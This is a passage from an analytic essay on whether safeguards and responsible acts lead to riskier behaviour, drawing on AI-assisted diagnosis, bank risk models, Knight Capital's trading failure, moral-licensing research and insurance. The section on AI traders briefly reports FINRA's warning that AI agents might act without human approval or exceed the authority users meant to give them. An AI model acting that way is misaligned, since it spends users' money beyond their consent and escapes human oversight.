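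Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. All could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others.

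The experiments and the Swedish trial are compatible, because the experiments contain far more errors than a good system would make. Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of how many errors are too many. If q is the share of cases with biased advice, the clinicians break even when:

2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

This gives q = 2.9/14.2, or about 20 per cent. By this measure, AI would help clinicians overall as long as fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and the figure would differ for other tasks. Still, a tool can mislead clinicians badly whenever it is wrong and improve their results on average. A system that deteriorates unnoticed, perhaps after a software update or a change in the patients it serves, could therefore start doing more harm than good while doctors trust it as much as before.

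Doctors may also lose some of the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, but the doctors were experienced and the fall is large.

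This matters for Utah, where the safeguards depend on a doctor being able to step in when the system refers a difficult case. Doctronic's system directs doctors' attention to some extent, since it declined to renew in 28 per cent of cases. But after the first phase, no doctor will see a renewal it approves before the patient receives the drug, whereas in Sweden a radiologist read even the images the AI rated lowest-risk. Utah could test whether that difference matters by randomly assigning patients to the AI or the usual process and comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

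## Finance: whether automated protection leads to larger bets

A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong, whereas a prescribing system makes mistakes one patient at a time. Banks and brokers have therefore had automated safeguards for decades. They also record their positions in money, so researchers can sometimes check whether positions grew after a safeguard was introduced.

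### Portfolio insurance before the 1987 crash

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that American pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. Despite the name, no insurance company covered the losses. The investor chose the lowest value the fund should reach, and a computer model calculated how many shares to sell as prices fell and buy as they rose.

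A simple version of the rule is:

Shares held = 3 × (value of fund − floor)

For example, a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in safe assets. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The rule then allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund has to sell $12 million of them. The table continues the example, in millions of dollars.

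| Share prices | Value of fund | Shares allowed | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100.0 | 60.0 | None |
| Fall 10% | 94.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| Fall another 10% | 89.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| Fall another 10% | 86.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The fund stays above its floor as long as it can sell at each step. If prices drop by more than a third before it can trade, its value falls below the floor.

Such a rule might encourage larger bets. If the same fund had no selling rule but wanted to keep $80 million even if share prices halved, it could hold only $40 million in shares. With the rule it holds $60 million, and if prices then halve overnight it ends up with $70 million. An investor who relies on protection that fails can therefore do worse than one who never had any. The rule also requires the fund to buy more shares when prices rise. If prices had risen by 10 per cent at the start, the fund would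 have bought another $12 million.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day fall. President Reagan appointed a task force, chaired by the banker Nicholas Brady, to find out why. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Under a typical model, insurers were meant to sell more than 20 per cent of these shares after a 10 per cent fall, much like the fund in the example. Prices had already fallen that far in the three days before the crash, which meant sales of at least $12 billion. Insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the time the market opened on Monday 19 October, so most of the selling was still to come.

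These figures are good evidence that the rule added to the selling, but they do not show that investors had bought more shares because they felt protected. The Task Force came closest to that claim when it remarked that an illusion of liquidity had led portfolio insurers to adopt strategies the market could not support, meaning that they falsely believed they could always find buyers. The investor George Soros argued more generally, in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, that beyond a certain point liquidity, or the illusion of it, does harm by encouraging investors to follow the trend.

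Jacobs (1997), in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, blamed the October 1987 crash on portfolio insurance and similar strategies, and warned that investors were still using their successors. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). Markets also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

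The extra shares were probably too few to explain the rise in prices before the crash. If protection had led insured funds to hold 50% more shares than they otherwise would have, as in the example, the extra holdings would have been $20 billion to $30 billion in a market worth more than $2 trillion. The same funds could do far more damage by all trying to sell within a few hours. To measure the licence effect, a researcher would need to compare how much each fund held in shares before and after it adopted the strategy, and set that change against the change at similar funds that did not adopt it.

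### Banks that measure their own risk

The evidence on bank lending is much better. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under Basel I, the international rules of 1988, a bank typically needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros of unsecured loans to a company, however risky the company was. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let a bank calculate the requirement with its own risk models, once its supervisor had approved them.

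The most important figure in these models is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The lower it is, the less capital the bank needs. For a company with a default probability of 0.38 per cent, the median in Germany, the requirement was about 5.19 euros per 100 euros lent instead of 8. A bank with 8 million euros of capital could therefore lend about 154 million to such companies instead of 100 million. By approving a model, the supervisor permits the bank to lend up to a legal limit based on the bank's own estimate of its risk.

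To get this permission from supervisors, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and it then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied, though they made about half of the loans.

Banks had their models approved one portfolio at a time, which gave Behn and colleagues an unusually good comparison between loans at the same bank. During the changeover, some loans were under approved models and others were still waiting. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. The table shows averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

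| | Approved models | Awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were too low when they reduced the need for capital and slightly too high when they did not affect it. The gap appeared every year, through both the recession and the recovery.

Differences between borrowers might still explain it, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved model and one without. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the coming year, and the estimates under approved models were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

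The shortfall was also greatest where a bank had most to gain. Under the Basel formula, lowering a low default probability saves more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. Among the quarter of loans that the models rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. The banks' estimates required 1.9 euros of capital per 100 euros of unsecured lending, while actual default rates would have required 6.1. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. Across all the approved portfolios, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by 34.7 billion euros, or 76 per cent.

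Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Risk estimates for existing loans did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new system, and a supervisor would have noticed if they had. Banks underestimated risk more in loans they made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers left out unfavourable impressions that are hard to quantify. A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is too optimistic can offer the best terms, so it ends up with the loans its model misjudges. Interest rates suggest this is not the full explanation, since banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. But Behn and colleagues had to infer those rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

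### What the approved models did to lending

Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. Within the 45 banks, loans in approved portfolios grew by about 8 per cent more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval. This second comparison is more convincing, because large banks might have grown faster anyway. Lending grew most to companies with low predicted default rates, as the regulators had intended, but the models understated risk most for those same companies.

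This is some of the clearest evidence of a licence effect in any field, because it includes a comparison group, the amount of lending and a measure of how accurately banks reported its risk. Approval let banks hold less capital against their loans, and they lent more, whether or not anybody felt safer. Regulators intended part of this reduction, since they had set the formula to require slightly less capital than the old rules as a reward for adopting it. On the German loans awaiting approval, however, the intended discount would have been only about 4 per cent.

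It is less clear whether the reform did net harm. In an early draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) concluded that it had increased banks' credit risk. In the 2021 version, they conclude more cautiously that the loans under approved models were at least as risky as the others and had less capital behind them, and they leave open whether the extra lending was worth it. A company that used a loan to build a profitable factory gained from the reform, but its bank had less capital to absorb losses. On the loans rated safest, a loss of 3 per cent would have exceeded the 1.9 per cent of capital that the rules required.

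The models now look more cautious. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with outcomes for loans to small and medium-sized companies across the European Union. Between 2017 and 2024, predicted default rates averaged 1.5 times the actual ones. But at the least cautious tenth of banks, predictions were around half the actual rate or lower, and excess caution at other banks cannot cover those banks' losses.

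Casellina and colleagues tested each grade of borrower at each bank to see whether defaults had exceeded predictions by more than chance would explain. The standard test, which treats defaults as independent, flagged 16.7 per cent of lending. But companies tend to fail together in a recession, and bad years tend to follow one another. Allowing for this reduced the share to about 3 per cent. Correcting the faulty estimates would lower the banks' main capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

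The two studies cover different borrowers and periods, so they do not contradict each other. Banks are also supposed to predict a long-run average default rate, which should be higher than actual defaults in good years. Part of the improvement may come from closer supervision. Casellina and colleagues report that the share of lending with faulty estimates has been falling, and think this is probably due to better data and larger safety margins. The European Central Bank began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 inspections of banks' models, and the latest Basel rules limit how far a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement below the standard one. The European Banking Authority runs a programme to make the models more consistent, and EBA (2026) reports continued progress. If these measures did reduce the underestimates, a licence based on a firm's own measurements needs somebody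 to keep comparing them with actual results.

### The controls Knight Capital had and lacked

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5. It requires brokers with direct access to the stock market to have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if the order is mistaken or would exceed a set limit on the money at risk. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Most of the rule applied from July 2011.

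Just over a year later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault at the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had stopped using its Power Peg trading software in 2003 but left it on its servers. The software split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares it had bought or sold, so that it would stop when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

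On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept trading, and by the time Knight stopped it, the firm had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

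Knight had many controls on paper. The table compares them with what the SEC found.

| What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router, the system that sent them to exchanges | A check that the orders leaving the router matched those entering it |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Any link between that limit and the router, so trading continued |
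| A screen that showed the firm's positions | Automatic alerts, or a display of the limits |
| Automatic emails about errors, 97 of them before the market opened | Anyone whose job was to act on them |
| Written procedures for reviewing the controls | A review of what would happen if the router failed |
| A certificate signed by the chief executive | A statement that the controls complied with the rule |

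The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepts that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements believed the same. They relied on an assessment that had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without examining which ones Knight lacked.

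Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Whether the rule restrained fast trading or legitimised it

Knight's failure looks like Green's account of oversight that reassures without protecting. Staff did the reviews and the chief executive signed the certificate, and the router still had no automatic cutoff. But the order does not show that the rule made Knight less careful. The decisions that left Power Peg in place and disabled its counter came years before the rule existed. The order also does not suggest that Knight traded more because it had a certificate.

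Ordinary moral hazard is not a good explanation either, because Knight bore the loss itself. According to the SEC (2013), the firm paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule. The accident had already cost it about 38 times as much. Knight therefore had a strong incentive to pay for a second technician to check the installation, which the SEC thought could have prevented the disaster. The firm seems to have misjudged the danger, and the prospect of paying for losses does little to make a firm address a risk it has not noticed.

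The rule restrained some trading by ending a practice in which some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. It may also have made fast trading more acceptable to exchanges and investors, who could now assume that every order had been through a filter. The two effects are hard to separate because the rule covered all brokers with market access at nearly the same time, as the federal standards covered all new cars in Peltzman's case. A researcher might get closer by comparing how fast trading later grew at brokers that already had strong controls in 2010 and at brokers that had to add them.

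### Halts that traders can see coming

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all share trading for a time if prices fall too far in a day. The halt gives people time to think and to find buyers. But a fund that plans to sell during the afternoon may sell at once if it expects a halt, and its sales push prices closer to the level that triggers one. Economists call this the magnet effect.

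China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The securities regulator suspended the system that evening. It said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the fall but had produced some magnet effect.

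Two bad days are weak evidence, since investors were also worried about the currency and about the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The thresholds were also unusually close together, so a trader who came back from the pause knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. The thresholds on American exchanges are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

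The magnet effect is about when investors sell, so it is not in itself a reason to make larger bets. A trading halt could even discourage them. The insured fund in the earlier example must be able to sell after every fall, so if it expects the market to close when it needs to sell, it should start with fewer shares.

### AI traders and agents that pay

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of creating new ones. Rule 15c3-5 already covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so a broker must filter an AI agent's orders like anyone else's. In September 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that hold named senior managers responsible for what their firms do. In December 2025 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, warned firms that AI agents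 might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them.

In trading, a firm is usually responsible for what its automated systems do. Responsibility for payments is less settled. American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers by a person to whom they have given access to their account. That exception is hard to apply to an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and the customer may have authorised it to buy a train ticket, but not the first-class ticket it chose.

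As with BYD's parking guarantee, customers will probably let agents do more if banks or AI companies bear the loss, and those companies will then have more reason to build limits into the payment system. Knight's $2 million limit shows that such limits need to block payments automatically, because an alert protects the customer only if somebody reads it in time.

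## Whether doing the responsible thing excuses later carelessness

In most of the cases so far, people took more risk because someone else would pay for a mistake or because a system seemed safer. Moral licensing, in which people feel that acting responsibly excuses later carelessness, would require neither. For example, a hospital manager might pay for an audit of a diagnostic program and then feel entitled to skip the next monthly check, even though the audit has not changed who pays for errors and may have revealed nothing about the program.

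The audit could work as credit or as a credential. If it works as credit, each lapse uses some up, so the manager will eventually need to do something good again to earn more. If it works as a credential, it makes a lapse look innocent and does not run out, but it helps only with acts that could have an innocent explanation. Clear rules about when to check would remove such explanations, so they would weaken a licence based on credentials but might do little about one based on credit.

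### Monin and Miller's experiments

Monin and Miller (2001) introduced the idea of credentials in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. They asked 132 Princeton students to choose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best qualified. In the photographs, some students saw this applicant as a white woman or a Black man, and the rest saw a white man. The other four were always white men.

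The students then imagined hiring either a salesperson to visit building sites or an officer for a police force whose members told racist jokes. They rated whether the job suited one sex or ethnicity better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant it suited a man or a white person better. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the Black man earlier averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4. Picking the best applicant took little virtue, but it seems to have made students more comfortable giving an answer that could look prejudiced.

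In a smaller experiment, Monin and Miller tested whether the audience has to know about the good deed. Some students gave their second answer to a new experimenter who they believed would not see their first. These students averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), while students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But the experiment had only 30 students, about ten per group.

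### What happened when researchers pooled the studies

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 experiments with 7,397 participants in total. On average, people who had done something good behaved worse afterwards than the comparison group by 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had done the good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

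The studies averaged only 81 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time, because only an observed effect of at least 0.44 would be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the effect. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

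Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias. They started from a later collection of studies and fixed several errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that the collection listed twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. The remaining 76 results averaged 0.27 before that correction for bias.

One of Kuper and Bott's methods fits a line showing how the effect shrinks as studies become more precise, then extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This gave an effect of −0.05, essentially zero. The other method estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, then calculates what the average effect would be if journals published every result. This gave 0.18. Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both estimates. Kuper and Bott warn that the first method can overcorrect,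 and they suspect that 0.18 is still too high because journals also publish results that narrowly miss significance.

Large replications suggest an equally small effect. One with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15, and two sets of studies with 801 and 1,274 participants found no effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment with 932 Americans recruited online. Credentials made almost no difference to answers about ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08). In the scenario about men and women, participants with credentials gave answers that were 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations less prejudiced, the opposite of what licensing predicts.

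Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies to repeat at random from the literature rather than choosing them. They tested 25 findings, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Licensing had appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but appeared in 8 per cent of the replications. Another 20 per cent of the replications showed people behaving consistently with their earlier act, and 72 per cent showed neither effect. All the replications took place online, however, where participants usually answer alone.

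### Why an audience may matter

Many of the failures may have occurred because participants were alone, since the analysis by Rotella and colleagues supports licensing only when someone is watching. The analysis covered 21,770 people and reports its results as g, which is d with a small adjustment for sample size. The table converts all the pooled estimates into the same probability as before.

| Estimate | Effect | Chance that someone who did the good deed behaves worse than someone who did not |
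|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, line through the results | −0.05 | 49% |
| Kuper and Bott, model of publication | 0.18 | 55% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.65 | 68% |
| Observed, corrected for publication bias | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | 0.13 | 54% |
| Unobserved, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | 50% |

After correction, Rotella and colleagues found evidence of an effect when people were observed and evidence of no effect when they weren't. In each case, the data were about nine times more likely under that conclusion than under its opposite. This suggests that good deeds free people mainly from worry about what others think. It conflicts with Monin and Miller's conclusion about self-image, but theirs was based on 30 students.

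These experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience, so those that had one may have differed in other ways, such as by being smaller and run in a laboratory. A statistical correction may not remove all the resulting bias. Rotella and colleagues also expected licensing to be weaker when the later act was clearly bad, as the credentials account implies, but did not find this.

A public good deed could act as a licence by changing what observers believe about a person. Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2026), in *Moral Licensing*, show how this could happen, using a model in which everyone can see some acts but only a small group can see others. In a simplified version, a person's concern for others, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Observers cannot see v, but they know that people do the right thing only if v is above some threshold t. They therefore estimate v at (1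 + t)/2 if the person does the right thing and t/2 if not, a difference of 1/2.

Now suppose a public good deed has already shown that v is at least p, where p is below t. A person who then behaves badly in front of the small group looks less selfish than before, because the group now estimates v at (p + t)/2. The gain from behaving well falls to:

(1 + t)/2 − (p + t)/2 = (1 − p)/2

If p is 0.4, the gain drops from 0.5 to 0.3, so the person has less reason to protect their reputation by behaving well.

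Hong and colleagues tested their full model in a laboratory, where donors decided how much to give and observers rated their generosity. Donors earned more money for higher ratings. As predicted, donors gave less in their less visible decisions than donors whose decisions were all equally visible. Increasing the share of public decisions reduced giving in both the public and the less visible ones. Because the experiment paid people for their reputation, it shows that they understand the incentive, but not how strong it is in ordinary life.

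For a company, the widely visible act might be a published safety commitment, and the less visible one a testing shortcut that only staff and contractors notice. This reasoning does not apply to a shortcut that nobody will discover, because the company was not avoiding it out of fear for its reputation. The same distinction would matter for AI developers' public pledges.

### Whether a company's good deeds make its workers careless

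Workers may also feel entitled to credit for what their company does. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a real job. When they told workers that the firm supported a good cause, 24 per cent more of them shirked. Some accounts cite the 2017 working paper instead, which covered more than 3,000 workers and reported 20 per cent.

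Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the working paper's experiment, in which workers transcribed images through an online marketplace without knowing that they were in a study. They could cheat by taking the part of their pay they received in advance and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Cheating was most common when the firm said it was donating on the workers' behalf, with 30 per cent more cheaters than in the comparison group.

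That pattern fits moral licensing, because the wording lets workers share the credit. But Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that in the working paper the main effect was statistically significant only with that wording, which companies rarely use. List and Momeni also found that cheating rose by 25 per cent when donations replaced 5 per cent of the wage and by 53 per cent when they replaced 29 per cent, though the lower pay may itself have encouraged people to cheat.

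Workers might also react badly to a firm's donation because they distrust its motives. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2017) explored this explanation. In its experiment, 61 per cent of temporary workers wrote a second set of advertising slogans when the firm offered no donation, compared with 52 per cent when it offered one. A worker who thinks the firm is using charity to get more work out of people may resent it and work less, without feeling any more virtuous.

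Burbano and Chiles found the opposite of what List and Momeni did. They hired online workers to leave five voicemails and report which ones they had left, and secretly owned the phone numbers so that they could check the reports. Workers who had read about the firm's social responsibility falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls on average, about the same reduction as signing an honour code produced, but they were no less likely to claim bonuses they had not earned. Together, the experiments suggest that the effect of a company's good deeds on its staff depends on how the company presents those deeds.

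The effect may also depend on whether the good deed was voluntary. According to Chicago Booth, Sam Yam and three colleagues surveyed employees in China and the United States and ran online experiments. They found that helping coworkers made people feel entitled to misbehave only if they had helped because of outside pressure. If this applies to safety work, staff who carry out checks only because a rule requires it may be more likely to feel they have earned a shortcut than staff who chose to do them.

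### Whether responsible companies later behave worse

Studies of companies are closer to real decisions about automation, but their evidence is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign companies to behave responsibly. *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) compared companies' earlier responsible conduct with how they later treated groups such as employees and customers. According to Nealon, writing for the University of California, companies that had behaved responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards, especially if their chief executives tried to appear moral.

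Ormiston and Wong explain this as leaders treating earlier good conduct as moral credit that permits later bad conduct. But the companies may have planned the bad conduct before they did anything good. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that could look racist tried to show beforehand that they were not racist. A company that intends to release a risky product might likewise publish a safety policy first. Safety policies would then be correlated with risky releases without causing them, though a policy might still help the company escape criticism.

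*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* uses more recent data to compare companies' social performance with a target based on their own past and their competitors' results. Companies that beat the target tended to do less good or more harm the following year, while those that fell short tended to improve. The *Supplementary Document to "Managerial Moral Self-Regulation"* gives results from 7,412 observations and finds much the same pattern with a separate index of companies' exposure to scandal.

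However, luck could produce the same pattern. A company that usually scores 50 might score 60 in a year when, by luck, nothing goes wrong, and 50 again the next. Its decline would look like licensing even if its managers had changed nothing. Similarly, a company whose score recovered after an unlucky year would seem to be making amends. The scandal index does not solve this, because a quiet year is also likely to be followed by a more typical one.

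Two other results support a psychological explanation. The decline was smaller at companies with more short-term investors, who leave managers less freedom to act on their own feelings, though these companies could differ in other ways. In separate experiments, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* traced the effect to how moral people felt. The experiments are the better evidence that good results can make managers feel licensed, but luck may account for much of the change in companies' scores.

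### When a penalty becomes a price

Liability could also make people less careful even if they haven't done a good deed first. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres in Haifa fined parents ten shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres withdrew the fine. A likely explanation is that parents had felt a duty not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine led them to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

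Suppose a manager can prevent a lapse by spending $400 and would pay up to $500 to avoid the guilt of causing one, so the manager takes the precaution. If the law then charges $200 for each lapse, and the manager comes to think that paying settles the matter, skipping the precaution saves $200. A charge above $400 would make the manager careful again.

Treating damages as a price can be harmless. If a lapse does $300 of harm and the firm pays for all of it, skipping a $400 precaution costs society less than taking it. This is how strict liability is supposed to work in Shavell's theory. Treating damages as a price becomes dangerous when the price is much lower than the harm, as happens when victims rarely trace the cause or the firm cannot afford to pay. The low price might then replace a sense of duty that had kept the firm more careful.

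Ten centres in one city cannot show how often fines backfire. The parents also dealt personally with the teachers they inconvenienced. A software company may never meet the people its product injures, so it may have less sense of duty to lose.

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that telling online workers about a firm's values reduced misconduct, as did warning them that the firm might monitor their work. But for workers who had received the warning, hearing about the values made little further difference, apparently because they felt less trusted. The warning therefore weakened the appeal to shared values, but unlike the fine in Haifa, it did not make behaviour worse overall.

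### When commitments make people consistent

Older research predicts that one responsible act will lead to more. In one experiment, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. They apparently came to see themselves as helpful and wanted to live up to that.

Monin and Miller suggest that the effect of a good act on later behavior depends on which act changes the meaning of the other. Someone who has helped before has a reason to agree to a large request if refusing would make the earlier help look insincere. The same person is freer to do something doubtful if the earlier act makes it look innocent. Donnelly and colleagues list several other conditions that researchers have proposed.

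| | Licensing more likely | Consistency more likely |
|---|---|---|
| How people think of the good deed | A specific action | A sign of their character |
| When it happened | Recently | Long ago |
| What it represents | Progress towards a goal | Commitment to a value |
| What it cost | Nothing | A real sacrifice |
| The later act | Open to an innocent explanation | A clear contradiction |

By these criteria, a company that promises to delay a product until it passes a named test should feel bound by the promise, because keeping it requires a sacrifice and breaking it would be obvious. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously requires little sacrifice and rules out almost nothing, so it is more likely to serve as a licence for later carelessness.

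The evidence for these conditions is thin. Blanken and colleagues tested several that theorists considered important and found no support for them, and Rotella and colleagues found that ambiguity made no difference. In the random replications, five findings showed consistency and two showed licensing, one of them only marginally significant. All five consistency findings concerned charitable giving or the environment. The best guess is therefore that a good deed has little effect on the next decision when people act without an audience.

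### Testing the idea on automation

None of these experiments tested whether a responsible act leads people to adopt automation or to supervise it less. The closest evidence is a survey by Wu and colleagues, which found that careful code reviewers were no laxer than other developers about an AI agent's actions. But the survey could not compare how the same developers behave with and without a prior responsible act.

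A direct test would have to separate licensing from a reasonable response to new information. A manager who gives an agent more freedom after a good audit may have learned that the agent is reliable. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some managers to commission an audit of an unrelated system, then having all the managers decide how much an agent may do without approval. If half of the first group announced the audit to colleagues who would also see the later decision, researchers could test whether licensing occurs only when other people know about the audit.

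## Whether insurers and safe harbours keep AI risk in check

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a financial reason to make sure its audits improve safety, whereas an audit that only makes managers feel responsible may do nothing for safety. The insurer can turn away careless customers, charge them more or require particular safeguards, which legal scholars call regulation by insurance. This reduces harm only if the insurer's checks prevent more accidents than the cover causes through moral hazard, the tendency of insured customers to take less care.

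### When insurers reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can make firms safer only if something was already making them too careless. For example, they may be judgment-proof, racing their competitors, or too optimistic about rare disasters. Whether insurers correct the problem depends on the type of customer, risk, insurer and market.

An insurer with a few large customers can inspect each of them, which is usually impractical with thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

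Insurers are better at limiting harm that appears quickly and is easy to trace. Asbestos injured people in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what the firms had done. Insurers also struggle with crime, because cover can attract it. A kidnapper, for example, may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can wait for claims and adjust its prices, but it has to study the danger beforehand if one disaster could ruin it.

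The most successful insurers have mostly been mutuals (owned by their policyholders) and specialists such as American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and inspects power stations. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds such as the American one for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so careless oil companies pay the same rate as careful ones.

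Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make customers safer, because an insurer that pays for safety improvements may lose the customer to a cheaper rival. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, but under a negligence rule it may prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge a firm by what is normal in its industry.

Trout's case studies of cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance mainly test whether insurers estimated losses well. For example, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with little data, but not one they have not imagined. However, accurate pricing does not necessarily prevent harm, because an insurer can stay profitable while its customers grow more careless, as long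 as premiums rise to match.

Studies of pollution insurance come closer to measuring harm. Trout cites research in which cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce it. This supports the idea that insurers work hardest to prevent disasters, but storage tanks are well understood and can be inspected, so the finding may not apply to AI.

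### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures, is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and it has been profitable for insurers. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32.4 per cent of cyber premiums.

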